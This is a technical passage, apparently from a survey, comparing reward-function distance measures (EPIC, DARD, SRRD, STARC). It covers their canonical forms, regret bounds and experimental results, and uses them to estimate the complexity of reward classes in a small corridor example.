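Both baselines, NPEC and ERC, gave wrong distances in PointMass, a task where an agent accelerates left or right along a line to reach the origin. One reward gave 1 near the origin, and another was a shaped version of it. The EPIC distance between them was correctly near zero, below 0.001. The NPEC distance was 0.58 for one such pair, and the ERC distance was 0.56. NPEC took more than eight hours to run all 25 comparisons by one of the paper's figures and 31 by another. EPIC took under two hours, and a rougher version with fewer samples took 17 seconds.

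EPIC can also distinguish rewards that the rollout method does not. On a 3×3 grid, Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards that have the same optimal policy when every move succeeds. If the agent may slip, one of them makes it worth taking a longer route away from a "cliff" with a penalty of 4. The EPIC distance between the two rewards was 0.27.

### Learnt rewards in a maze

The main experiment used PointMaze, in which the agent has to go around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues learnt rewards in four ways: by fitting the true reward directly, by learning from comparisons between pieces of behaviour, and by using two versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. They measured each learnt reward's distance from the true reward, using moves made by a random policy, an expert, or a mixture that switched between the two. They then trained new agents on each reward, both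 in the original maze and in one with the wall moved so that agents trained in the original maze would run into it. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Reward | EPIC, random moves | EPIC, expert moves | EPIC, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Direct fit | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
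| Adversarial, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

EPIC ranked the four learnt rewards in the same order whichever moves it used, and its distances changed by less than a factor of two. NPEC was far less stable. On random moves, it put the states-only adversarial reward 96 times as far from the true reward as the comparison-based reward, but on expert moves only twice as far.

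The distances, measured only in the original maze, correctly predicted which rewards would work in the new one. But four rewards are a small sample, and the prediction was fairly easy because two were good and two were bad. The distances ranked the two good rewards in the wrong order for the new maze, where the comparison-based reward did better than both the direct fit and the true reward.

The adversarial rewards also show that a policy can perform well during reward learning even if the learned reward is poor. Adversarial methods train a policy alongside the reward. In the original maze, these policies scored −5.4 and −5.1, about as well as agents trained on the true reward, but agents trained from scratch on the finished rewards did terribly.

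Gleave and colleagues designed Mirage, the last reward in the table, to defeat all three distances. It equals the true reward except near a spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives more reward than at the goal. Random agents rarely reach that spot and experts almost never do, so Mirage scores better on their moves than any of the learnt rewards. The mixture gets around the wall often enough to reveal the difference. A method that only evaluates a reward on sampled moves cannot detect errors on moves outside the sample.

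### Moves that cannot happen

To find m(s), EPIC needs the reward for jumping from s to every other state, including jumps that the environment doesn't allow. If the corridor's exit counts as a state where the agent stays, there are 5 × 2 × 5 = 50 triples of state, action and next state, of which only 10 are possible. The rewards for possible moves are therefore not enough to determine EPIC's canonical reward.

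Suppose one reward gives 1 for entering the exit from any other state, and another gives 1 only for entering it from state 3. The exit can be entered only from state 3, so the two rewards agree on every possible move. But the EPIC distance between them is 0.17, with uniform weights on states and on the ten possible moves. If we add a million to the reward for the impossible jump from state 0 to the exit, the new reward is 0.70 from the original, almost as far as an unrelated reward.

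This is partly intentional, because someone might later build a shortcut from state 0 to the exit, and then the million would matter a great deal. But a learnt reward model's output for an impossible jump is usually arbitrary, because no training data resembles it. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. EPIC averages many such arbitrary outputs into the canonical reward.

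### DARD

Wulfe and colleagues' alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses a model of the environment to choose the moves. Its canonical reward is

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S'') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S', A, S'')],

where S' is now a state that the agent could reach in one move from s, and S'' is one that it could reach in one move from s'. Potentials cancel as before, and the Pearson distance again removes scale and shift.

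The first two averages use only possible moves. The last one can include impossible moves, because it pairs a successor of s with a successor of s'. For the move from 1 to 2 in the corridor, S' is 0 or 2 and S'' is 1 or 3, so one of the four pairs is a jump from 0 to 3. These jumps are short, and Wulfe and colleagues expect a learnt reward to be more reliable for them than for random jumps. DARD never evaluates the jump from 0 to the exit, so the million does not affect its result. It does evaluate jumps to the exit from states 1 and 2, and its distance between the two versions of the sparse reward is 0.32, which is larger than EPIC's.

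Wulfe and colleagues compared the distances in two simulated tasks. In Bouncing Balls, an agent has to reach a goal without hitting moving balls, and in Reacher, a robot arm has to touch a target. The table gives each reward's distances from the true reward, measured on random moves, and the average true return of agents trained on it.

| Reward | Balls: DARD | Balls: EPIC | Balls: return | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: return |
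|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 9.6 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 82.4 |
| Shaped, with noise on impossible moves | 0.000 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0.000 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Direct fit | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Direct fit, trained on impossible moves too | 0.012 | 0.014 | 11.9 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 80.4 |
| Comparisons | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

The two direct fits are the best evidence that impossible moves caused EPIC's errors. Both learnt the same shaped reward and produced equally good agents in Bouncing Balls, but the EPIC distance was 0.690 for the ordinary fit and 0.014 for the one also trained on impossible moves. In Reacher, EPIC ranked the comparison-based reward closer to the true reward than the ordinary direct fit, although agents trained on the comparison-based reward earned less than half as much. DARD ranked the two correctly,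 but its distances of 0.050 and 0.064 barely reflect the large gap in returns.

### What DARD gives up

DARD needs a model of the environment, and it assumes the environment will not change much after the comparison. Learnt models worked nearly as well as exact ones in most tests, but errors in a model can hide differences between rewards. Wulfe and colleagues imagine a driving model that never predicts a collision. Two rewards that differ only on collisions might then appear equivalent, unless the coverage distribution contains collisions. They prove that shaping doesn't affect DARD, but give no bound on regret.

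DARD also works badly where neighbouring moves earn almost the same reward, because subtracting the average of nearby rewards removes most of the signal and leaves the noise. In PointMaze, a directly fitted reward had a DARD distance of 0.195 on random moves, against 0.015 for EPIC. When Wulfe and colleagues made each time step five times as long, so that neighbouring moves differed more, the DARD distance fell to 0.016.

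For measuring complexity, the most serious loss is that DARD's canonical reward generally leaves the shaping class. Its last average depends on s and s' jointly, so it usually cannot be split into a potential for each state. For example, suppose a sparse reward gives 1 for entering the exit from any other state. DARD turns it into −0.5 for backing away from state 3, 0.05 for entering the exit and 0 for every other move. "Always go right" is still the only optimal policy. However, the advantages of going left shrink to a twentieth of their original values in states 0 to 2 and grow to 2.7 times the original in state 3. They are no longer proportional to the original advantages, so the new reward is not even in the same ordering class.

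We can learn little about a class from the length of the reward that DARD's formula produces. That reward cannot be much more complex than the simplest member of the class, since a program can compute it by applying the formula to that member. But it could be much simpler, because we have no guarantee that a member of the class can be recovered from it.

### When most rewards are missing

Even possible moves may have no known reward, for instance when the only data are records of past behaviour. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) show in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* that this distorts EPIC's averages. They took eight states with a reward of 1 for every move, shaped it with random potentials of magnitude up to 20, and computed the canonical value of one move 1,000 times. With every reward available, the result was always the same. With about a third missing, its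 standard deviation was 2.84, and with 77% missing it was 7.36. The potentials no longer cancel because the usual way of estimating EPIC divides by the number of moves there would be if none were missing, rather than the number in the data.

Their replacement, SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance), has a longer canonical form:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)].

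| Symbol | States it covers |
|---|---|
| S₁ | Successors of s' |
| S₂ | Successors of s, except terminal states |
| S₃ | Starting states of all sampled moves |
| S₄ | Successors of S₃ |
| S₅ | Successors of S₁ |
| S₆ | Successors of S₂ |

The first three averages resemble DARD's, except that the third covers the whole sample, as it does in EPIC. On their own, these three would leave the potentials of S₁ to S₄ uncancelled. Each of the other four averages cancels one of these potentials and introduces that of S₅ or S₆. The potentials of S₅ and S₆ each appear twice with opposite signs, so they cancel too. Only the last two averages pair states that may have no move between them. Some of the necessary rewards should still be in the sample, because S₂ is part of S₃ and S₁ is part of S₄.

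Nyanhongo and colleagues also derive limits on the error that missing rewards can cause. If P is the largest potential and Z the largest reward, the limits are P/Z for EPIC, 2P/(3Z) for DARD and P/(3Z) for SRRD. These limits support SRRD less than they appear to, because the leftover potential has the same worst-case limit of 2P for all three. The proof divides 2P by Z times the number of terms left in the formula, which is two for EPIC, three for DARD and six for SRRD, so SRRD has the lowest limit because its formula has the most terms. Nyanhongo and colleagues accept that the order may differ in practice.

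The experiments are more convincing. On 20×20 grids, Nyanhongo and colleagues took separate samples from a reward and a shaped version of it, so the true distance between the two was 0. SRRD's estimate came close to 0 with fewer sampled moves than DARD or EPIC needed. When agents could move only to neighbouring squares, which kept the sample below 10% of all conceivable moves, EPIC did hardly better than correlating the rewards without first putting them in canonical form. SRRD's advantage depends on the rewards differing mostly by shaping. With random noise of up to five times the largest reward, all the methods performed about equally badly.

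In another experiment, a classifier had to identify which agent a reward came from by finding the most similar rewards with known agents. The tests covered seven domains, including StarCraft II, robot manipulation and hospital records, with four kinds of reward in each. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 cases and than DARD in 24. Many of the gains were small. For one kind of learnt reward on the grid, accuracy was 84.9% with EPIC, 85.0% with DARD and 86.2% with SRRD. The gap was larger in a drone combat game, where SRRD reached 78.3% and EPIC 63.7%.

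Apart from a constant, each term that SRRD adds to the reward depends on s alone or on s' alone, which is an improvement on DARD. The canonical reward stays in the shaping class only if these terms also come from the same potential, and Nyanhongo and colleagues show that they do if S₃ and S₄ have the same distribution. Their regret bound, which is twice EPIC's, relies on this assumption.

The corridor violates it. If the agent stays at the exit once it gets there and the sample contains all ten possible moves equally often, a fifth of the moves start at the exit but three tenths end there. For the sparse reward, SRRD's canonical form then contains a bonus on top of the shaping: 0.0225 for each move from state 2, 0.045 for each move from state 3 and 0.09 for each step spent at the exit. No potential can produce this bonus, so the complexity of the canonical form is not a reliable measure of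 the complexity of the class.

*Calculus on MDPs* criticises EPIC for evaluating impossible moves and DARD for changing the shaping class, and recommends the divergence-free reward as a canonical form that does neither. But computing this form requires a reward for every move on its list. If the records are incomplete, one could list only the sampled moves, but two samples with different moves could then give different canonical values for the moves they share.

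## What does STARC add?

EPIC, DARD and SRRD are built to ignore potential shaping but not S'-redistribution, so they can place two rewards far apart even if both rank all policies the same way. In *A General Framework for Reward Function Distances*, Jenner, Skalse and Gleave (2022) called EPIC and DARD ad hoc and proposed a general class of distances that includes EPIC as a special case. A year later, Skalse and colleagues introduced STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), a family of distances that are zero exactly when two rewards belong to the same ordering class. They also proved that a STARC distance gives upper and lower bounds on regret.

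### Three steps

A STARC distance applies to one environment, with known transition probabilities and a known discount rate. It compares two rewards in three steps:

1. Replace each reward R with a canonical version c(R). The map c must be linear, and c(R) may differ from R only by shaping and S'-redistribution. Two rewards must have the same canonical version exactly when they differ only in those ways.
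2. Divide c(R) by its size, measured with a norm such as L1 or L2. If c(R) is zero everywhere, leave it as it is.
3. Measure the distance between the two results, for example with the norm of their difference.

Step 2 removes positive scaling, the one remaining change that preserves the ranking.

Skalse and colleagues give two examples of a suitable c. Value-adjusted levelling (VAL) uses a fixed reference policy, which can be any policy at all, and sets

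c(R)(s, a, s') = E[R(s, a, S') − V(s) + γV(S')].

Here V(s) is the reference policy's expected return from s under R, and the average is over the states S' that the action can lead to. This average removes the effect of S'-redistribution. Shaping with a potential Φ lowers V(s) by Φ(s), so the two V terms cancel what the shaping added.

Under VAL, the reference policy's average canonical reward is 0 in every state. If the reference policy always takes the same action, VAL is therefore the same as the economists' anchor with that action's reward set to 0. In the corridor, VAL leaves the sparse reward unchanged if the reference policy is "always go left", and converts it to its advantage function if the reference policy is "always go right".

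The other example, the minimal canonicalisation, picks the reward with the smallest norm among all those that differ from R by shaping and S'-redistribution. For the L2 norm, there is always exactly one such reward. In the corridor, it is the divergence-free reward, provided the exit's potential stays at 0. Skalse and colleagues recommend the minimal canonicalisation for theory but left it out of their experiments because it takes too long to compute.

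They also remark that V may come from a different environment, chosen to make the calculation easy. This still removes shaping, but rewards that differ only by S'-redistribution can then have different canonical rewards. On the slippery floor, the sparse reward is equivalent to one that gives 0 for getting out and 4 for slipping. In a dry corridor, going right from state 3 is worth 1 under the sparse reward and 0 under the second reward. If V comes from the dry corridor, the canonical rewards for going right from state 3 on the slippery floor are −0.02 and 0.8, although they should be equal.

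### The distance between two corridor rewards

The next table compares the sparse reward with "−1 for going left". It uses VAL with "always go right" as the reference policy, and L1 norms for the other two steps. Going right always has a canonical reward of 0, so the table shows only the left moves.

| State | Sparse, canonical | Divided by 0.588 | −1 for left, canonical | Divided by 4 | Difference |
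|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.0729 | −0.124 | −1 | −0.25 | 0.126 |
| 1 | −0.1539 | −0.262 | −1 | −0.25 | 0.012 |
| 2 | −0.171 | −0.291 | −1 | −0.25 | 0.041 |
| 3 | −0.19 | −0.323 | −1 | −0.25 | 0.073 |

The differences add up to a distance of about 0.252. The largest possible distance is 2, between a reward and its negative.

The two rewards have the same optimal policy, so an agent that perfectly optimised "−1 for going left" would also be optimal under the sparse reward. The distance between the rewards is still greater than zero because they rank imperfect agents differently. For example, suppose one agent starts at state 0, bumps into the wall 86% of the time and walks straight out once it gets away. Another walks to state 3 and then shuttles between states 3 and 2 forever. Both have an expected return of −3.84 under "−1 for going left", but under the sparse reward the first earns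 0.449 and the second earns nothing. The best possible sparse return from state 0 is 0.729, so someone who wanted a high sparse return but used "−1 for going left" to choose between these agents could lose 62% of that maximum. No other pair of policies gives a larger loss.

### An upper and a lower bound on regret

Skalse and colleagues define regret in a way that covers such cases. Let J₁ and J₂ be a policy's expected returns under the rewards R₁ and R₂. Suppose someone replaces policy π₁ with a policy π₂ that does at least as well by R₂, so J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁). If R₁ is the true reward, the regret is J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂). The worst-case regret is the largest such loss divided by the gap between the best and worst policies' returns under R₁.

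A distance d is sound if there is a constant U, the same for all pairs of rewards, such that

worst-case regret ≤ U × d(R₁, R₂).

It is complete if there is also a positive constant L such that

worst-case regret ≥ L × d(R₁, R₂).

A further condition requires the distance to be 0 when both rewards make all policies equally good. A small value of a sound distance guarantees low regret, and a large value of a complete distance means that some choice of policies leads to high regret. Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is both sound and complete.

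Gleave and colleagues had ruled out a lower bound for arbitrary environments, but STARC can give one because it uses the transition probabilities. For example, if neither the next state nor the reward depends on the action, all policies are equally good. STARC gives every such reward a canonical version of zero in that environment, so the distance between any two of them is 0.

The proof of soundness starts from the two rewards after step 2. If they differ by at most δ on any move, a policy's returns under them differ by at most δ/(1 − γ), because the discounted differences form a geometric series. Choosing π₂ over π₁ based on the wrong reward therefore loses at most twice that much return, since the wrong reward can overstate π₂'s return and understate π₁'s by up to that amount each. Multiplying by the size of c(R₁) converts the loss to the original scale, and this size is at most a constant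 times the range of J₁.

The last claim depends on what canonicalisation removes. If a canonical reward has a range of zero, it must be zero everywhere, because otherwise the zero reward would have two canonical versions. The range is therefore a norm on canonical rewards, and any two norms on a finite-dimensional space agree up to constant factors.

The proof of completeness describes each policy by its occupancy measure, which records how often the policy makes each move, with later moves discounted. Multiplying these frequencies by the rewards and adding up gives the expected return. Each reward therefore defines a direction in the space of occupancy measures along which the return rises. If two rewards R₁ and R₂ have different directions, shifting the occupancy measure at right angles to R₂'s direction can change the return under R₁ while leaving the return under R₂ unchanged. A wider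 angle between the directions allows a larger change, and the STARC distance is at most a constant times that angle.

The corridor is small enough to show this in a plot of every policy's returns from state 0, with "−1 for going left" on the horizontal axis and the sparse reward on the vertical one. The points fill a triangle with corners at (0, 0.729) for always going right, (−3.84, 0) for shuttling between states 3 and 2, and (−10, 0) for always going left. The worst-case regret of 0.449 is the triangle's greatest height along any vertical line. If the two rewards were in the same ordering class, all the points would lie on one rising line and the worst-case regret would be zero.

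### Why EPIC is not sound

EPIC also has a regret bound, which Skalse and colleagues extend from optimal policies to any two policies. But the bound multiplies the distance by the L2 norm of the true reward, whereas soundness requires multiplying it by the range of returns. The norm can be very large even when the range is small, because S'-redistribution can make rewards arbitrarily large without changing any policy's return.

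Suppose one reward on the slippery floor gives 101 for getting out and −400 for slipping, and another gives 99 and −400. Going right from state 3 succeeds 80% of the time, so its expected reward is 0.8 under the first and −0.8 under the second. The first is equivalent to the sparse reward and the second to its negative, so they rank all policies in opposite orders. Yet with uniform weights on states, actions and all conceivable moves, the EPIC distance between them is only about 0.002, because the behaviourally irrelevant −400 is the same in both and makes up most of their canonical rewards. Larger rewards and penalties could bring the distance arbitrarily close to 0. VAL averages over the outcomes first, so STARC places the two rewards as far apart as possible.

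EPIC isn't complete either. Take two rewards, where one gives 1 for staying in s₁ and 0.5 for moving to s₂, and the other swaps these values. They always rank policies the same way, but EPIC gives them a positive distance.

DARD fails completeness in an environment where three states follow one another in a circle whatever the agent does. Skalse and colleagues take two rewards that differ only on impossible moves. All policies are equally good under both rewards, but DARD gives a positive distance between them. The example only works if the coverage distribution includes impossible moves, so it matters less when moves are sampled from an agent's actual behaviour. Skalse and colleagues also note that applying DARD's formula twice can give a different result from applying it once, and that nobody has shown whether DARD gives an upper bound on regret.

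### How much the constants matter

If two distances are both sound and complete, each is at most a constant times the other. Skalse and colleagues call their result essentially a complete answer to how to measure the distance between rewards, and conclude that nobody can improve on STARC without giving up some of its properties.

Consider a "bonus" reward for the corridor, which gives 1 for entering the exit and 0.2 for each step right from state 0. An agent at state 0 can collect the 0.2 on every second move by shuttling between states 0 and 1, which is worth 0.2/(1 − 0.81) = 1.05. Walking out is worth 0.929, so the best policy from state 0 is never to leave, which earns nothing under the sparse reward.

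The table gives the distance of each reward from the sparse one for three reference policies, with L1 norms throughout.

| | −1 for going left | Bonus reward |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret from state 0 | 62% | 100% |
| Distance, "always go right" | 0.252 | 0.524 |
| Distance, random moves | 0.260 | 0.429 |
| Distance, "always go left" | 0.462 | 0.333 |

All three are valid STARC distances, but the last one ranks the two rewards in the wrong order. It places the reward that keeps the agent in the corridor closer to the sparse reward than the one that has the same optimal policy as the sparse reward. This can happen because STARC distances are equivalent only up to constants, so they need not rank rewards in the same order.

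The proof's constants can also be too large to be useful. For the sparse reward and "−1 for going left", the steps above limit the loss to 0.588 × 2 × 10 × 0.252, or about 2.96. That bound is four times the range of 0.729, so it rules out nothing. The true worst-case loss is 0.449.

U, L and the distance itself also depend on the environment. In the corridor with 1,024 states before the exit, the same two rewards are about 1.89 apart when the reference policy is "always go right". Most of the sparse reward's penalties then lie near the exit, while the other reward spreads its penalties evenly. The same distance, such as 0.3, can carry different risks in different environments.

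### Tests in random environments

Since the theorems leave the choice of norms open, Skalse and colleagues compared 223 measures experimentally. They generated 192 environments with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount rate of 0.95, and drew 16 pairs of random rewards for each. Nearly all random rewards are about the same distance apart, so they also took 16 steps along the line from one reward in each pair to the other. This gave 49,152 comparisons, ranging from very similar rewards to unrelated ones.

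For each comparison, they found the best policy under each reward and calculated how much it lost under the other reward, as a share of the range. They then correlated the average of the two losses with each distance. The table shows the results for using the same norm in steps 2 and 3, and for the best combination of norms they tried.

| Canonicalisation | L2 norms | L1 norms | Best combination |
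|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.597 | 0.633 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.814 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.824 | 0.861 |
| Smallest reward by shaping alone | 0.778 | 0.815 | 0.815 |
| VAL without averaging over outcomes | 0.782 | 0.800 | 0.876 |
| VAL | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.873 |

The main comparison uses L2 norms, as the original EPIC and DARD do. EPIC's correlation was 0.778, DARD's was 0.782 and VAL's was 0.856. VAL also beat EPIC's canonicalisation in 40 of the 42 combinations of norms. But the highest correlation, 0.876, came from a measure that isn't a STARC distance. It skips the averaging step and uses a norm that weights each move by its probability. This removes impossible moves and gives unlikely ones less weight, which Skalse and colleagues suspect has much the same effect as removing S'-redistribution. With a weighted norm, DARD improved to 0.861, slightly better than VAL with L2 norms.

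Impossible moves probably had an unusually large influence here. Each action could lead to only about five of the 32 states, but the random rewards assigned a value to all 32, so most of the numbers in each reward had no effect on behaviour. A learnt reward might contain less of this noise. Skalse and colleagues describe STARC's correlation as potentially much tighter than EPIC's and DARD's, whereas Nyanhongo and colleagues call the improvement marginal.

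The choice of norm mattered about as much as the choice of canonicalisation. Among the versions of VAL that included step 2, correlations ranged from 0.707 to 0.873, although all are STARC distances with the same guarantees. The experiment also measured regret only for optimal policies. By that measure, the sparse reward and "−1 for going left" have no regret, so correctly separating them would count as an error.

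### Estimating the distance for a robot arm

The theorems assume finitely many states and actions, but VAL needs only sampled moves and an estimate of V, so one can still calculate it in continuous environments. Skalse and colleagues tried this in Reacher, the simulated robot arm that Wulfe and colleagues also used. They trained a neural network to estimate V for an agent that moves at random. They used L2 norms, under which equivalent rewards should be 0 apart, unrelated ones about 1.41 and opposite ones 2.

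| Compared with the true reward | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| The same reward with random shaping | 0.897 |
| A reward with a second, less important target | 1.257 |
| A random reward | 1.378 |
| The negative of the true reward | 1.706 |

The rewards are in the right order, but the shaped reward should have a distance of 0. Skalse and colleagues suggest that noise can only increase the distance because the calculation adds up absolute values, but that doesn't explain the last row, where the estimate is too low. It is more likely that errors in the estimates of V weaken the correlation between the two canonical rewards, whether positive or negative, and so pull every distance towards 1.41. Someone could not tell from a distance of 0.897 whether a learnt reward was equivalent to the true one, though they could still use such distances to rank several candidates.

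Nyanhongo and colleagues object to the amount of computation STARC requires. Comparing rewards directly was meant to avoid training an agent, but estimating the value function V is an iterative process that can take about as long. Skalse and colleagues consider their distances quick to compute. The reference policy never changes, so nobody has to search for a good policy, which is often the hardest part of training. But EPIC and DARD need only averages over sampled rewards, not a value function.

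### Later work

The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents STARC as the successor to EPIC and DARD, and describes such distances as especially suitable for offline tests on data that includes the true rewards.

*Learning from Failures* (2025), which infers reward models from the behaviour of language models, uses "STARC" for a different measure, "Scale and Translation Adjusted Reward Correlation". This is the average squared error between the learnt scores and the true ones, after rescaling and shifting the true scores to fit as well as possible. It involves no shaping and no environment, and unlike the original STARC, it can rate a useless reward as nearly perfect. If a learnt reward gives every output the same score, shrinking the true scores towards zero and shifting them to match makes the error as small as one likes.

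STARC's main theoretical application is to inverse reinforcement learning. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask how wrong an inferred reward can be when the observer has a slightly wrong model of the agent. Earlier work either tested only whether the inferred reward was equivalent to the true one, or measured the error with an L2 distance that shaping can distort. Skalse and Abate use STARC with the minimal canonicalisation and L2 norms, and halve the result so that distances run from 0 to 1.

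They prove that if the observer's model ignores shaping, as all the standard ones do, then even the smallest error in the discount rate removes any guarantee that the inferred reward is within a distance of 0.5 of the true one. By their formula, a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the two rewards. That is a large error, but they overstate it when they describe rewards this far apart as nearly unrelated, since rewards at right angles are about 0.71 apart.

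In the corridor, the error can be as large as possible. Suppose an agent with the sparse reward and a discount rate of 0.91 always goes right, but the observer believes the rate is 0.9. The observer might infer a reward of 100 for every ordinary move and 1,001 for leaving. At a rate of 0.9, staying forever is worth 100/0.1 = 1,000, so leaving is slightly better and the inferred reward fits the behaviour. At the true rate of 0.91, staying forever is worth 100/0.09, or about 1,111, so the best policy is never to leave. At that rate, the inferred reward is a shaped multiple of the sparse reward's negative, so it reverses the ranking of every pair of policies. The observer's estimate is off by only 0.01, and published estimates of people's discount rates differ by much more than that.

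Skalse and Abate prove the same result for errors in the transition probabilities. S'-redistribution can magnify these errors, as it did when the slippery floor partly dried. Small errors in the observed policy can be just as harmful. A Boltzmann-rational agent with a very small reward acts almost at random, and so does one with the negative of that reward, so a tiny change in the observed action probabilities can turn the inferred goal into its opposite. An error in β is harmless, because it only changes the scale of the inferred reward.

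These are worst cases, and a learner won't necessarily pick the worst reward that fits. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the analysis to a set of likely rewards, such as those of low complexity. If the true reward is probably simple and the learner also looks for a simple one, the only errors that matter are those where it mistakes one simple reward for another. But the restriction would have to be tight to exclude the corridor example, because "100 for each move and 1,001 for leaving" is also a short description.

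## Can a reward distance help to count complexity?

Skalse and Abate's idea of considering only simple rewards requires a measure of simplicity. A reward distance can't provide one, because it measures how differently two rewards rank policies, regardless of how long their descriptions are. In the 1,024-state corridor, the sparse reward and a randomly shaped version of it are at a STARC distance of 0, but their descriptions differ in length by about 3,000 bits. The sparse reward and its negative are as far apart as two rewards can be, but one extra instruction turns one into the other.

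A reward distance can still help with counting bits, for example by checking a simplification. Suppose someone wants a shorter replacement for the reward shaped with (3, 1, 4, 2, 0) in the five-state corridor. The sparse reward and "−1 for every move" are both at distance 0 from it, so either can replace it. "−1 for going left" is also short and has the same optimal policy, but its distance of 0.252 shows that it lies outside the ordering class.

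Reward distances also provide a canonical form, so we can encode one reward instead of an infinite class. For example, *Calculus on MDPs* shows that if the class allows only shaping, it has exactly one divergence-free member. The canonical reward's description length matches the class complexity up to a constant. But a negligible change to a reward can increase the class complexity without limit.

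### A thousand random digits

Suppose we add a penalty to the sparse reward for bumping into the wall at state 0, and the penalty is less than a millionth but has a thousand random digits. The advantage of going left at state 0 is now −0.0729 minus the penalty, and the other advantages stay the same. Anyone who has a member of the ordering class can recover the penalty from the ratio between the advantages at states 0 and 1. The digits take about 3,320 bits, so even the shortest member of the class needs about that many, and another thousand digits would double the number.

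With L1 norms and "always go right" as the reference policy, the distance between the new reward and the sparse one is less than 0.000003. The optimal-policy class is more robust, because a tiny change in the reward can affect the optimal policies only by breaking ties between actions.

Learnt rewards have this problem because every estimate contains some noise. The search in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* removed shaping, but the learnt rewards still looked noisy. The complexity of the exact equivalence class would include that noise as part of the goal.

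### The shortest reward within ε

Data compression offers a remedy. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*, study the shortest description that reproduces an object to within a chosen error. They work with strings of bits, but the definition carries over to rewards. Let d be a STARC distance and ε the largest distance one is willing to accept. The approximate class complexity of R is

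K_ε(R | E) = the smallest K(R' | E) of any reward R' with d(R, R') ≤ ε.

All members of an ordering class are at distance 0 from one another, so starting from any of them gives the same result. At ε = 0 the result equals the class complexity, and it never rises as ε grows. For the reward with a thousand random digits, it falls by more than 3,000 bits once ε reaches 0.000003, because the sparse reward is then within distance ε.

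One of Vereshchagin and Vitányi's examples shows the same kind of drop. They added random noise to a simple black-and-white picture of a cross and used a compression program to estimate how many bits different approximations needed. Reproducing the noisy picture exactly took about 3,100 bits. The best approximation at about 250 bits differed from the original clean cross by only three pixels. Beyond that point, extra bits mostly went into copying the noise. The curve of error against bits levelled off sharply there, so one could have found the right number of bits without seeing the clean picture.

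Not every curve has such a bend. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that, for a wide range of error measures, the curves can take almost any shape that the basic constraints allow. Their theorems assume that only finitely many objects lie within a given error of an approximation, which is false for rewards, but one can see different shapes in the long corridor too. With the random penalties from 1 to 8 for going left, rounding to fewer levels saves bits gradually:

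| Penalties in the stand-in | Distance from the original | Bits for the penalties |
|---|---|---|
| All eight values | 0 | 3,072 |
| 1.5, 3.5, 5.5 or 7.5 | about 0.11 | 2,048 |
| 2.5 or 6.5 | about 0.22 | 1,024 |
| 4.5 everywhere | about 0.44 | almost none |

The last stand-in is a multiple of "−1 for going left". A more efficient code might need fewer bits at the middle two distances, but no single value of ε separates a simple goal from noise here. Reporting the score at several values of ε would distinguish this reward from the one with a thousand random digits.

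Skalse and Abate prove a result that shows how coarsely one may round. They use the STARC distance that runs from 0 to 1. Apart from changes that preserve the ranking of policies, a rule for altering rewards keeps every reward within ε exactly when it never changes one by more than sin(2 arcsin ε) times the L2 norm of its canonical form. For small ε, this factor is about 2ε. (The result covers values of ε below 0.5.)

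In the five-state corridor, the divergence-free reward has an L2 norm of about 0.25. Rounding its eight entries to two decimal places changes it by at most 0.014, or about 6% of that norm, so the reward distance between the rounded and original rewards is at most 0.03. The rounded entries lie between −0.12 and 0.06 in steps of 0.01, so 5 bits are enough for each. The whole reward then takes 40 bits, while the exact fraction for the exit move alone took 50.

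ε must also stay below the distance to the zero reward. On the scale from 0 to 2, the zero reward is at distance 1 from every reward with a non-zero canonical form. At ε = 1 it could stand in for any goal, and the approximate class complexity would be almost nothing for every agent.

### From ε to regret

By STARC's upper bound, if a stand-in is within ε of the true reward, choosing between policies by the stand-in loses at most Uε of the range of returns. To keep the loss to at most 10%, one would set ε to 0.1/U. But Skalse and colleagues prove only that U exists, and its value depends on the environment, so one has to calculate it for each application.

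For the sparse reward in the five-state corridor, the loss can be bounded directly. With "always go right" as the reference policy, only left moves have non-zero canonical rewards. Starting from state 0, every policy's discounted number of left moves in any one state is at most 10. Two policies therefore differ by at most 10 in each count, and optimizing a stand-in at L1 distance ε loses at most 10ε. Multiplying by 0.588 restores the original scale, and dividing by the range of 0.729 gives a loss of at most 8.1ε. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 10% requires an ε of about 0.012.

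An ε of 0.3 is far looser. It lets "−1 for going left" stand in for the sparse reward, although using it to compare imperfect agents can lead to a 62% loss. It also allows a worse stand-in, which gives 1 for entering the exit and 0.1 for bumping into the wall at state 0. This reward is 0.248 from the sparse one, slightly closer than "−1 for going left". Yet an agent at state 0 can earn 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 by bumping into the wall forever, which is more than the 0.729 for walking out but earns nothing under the sparse reward.

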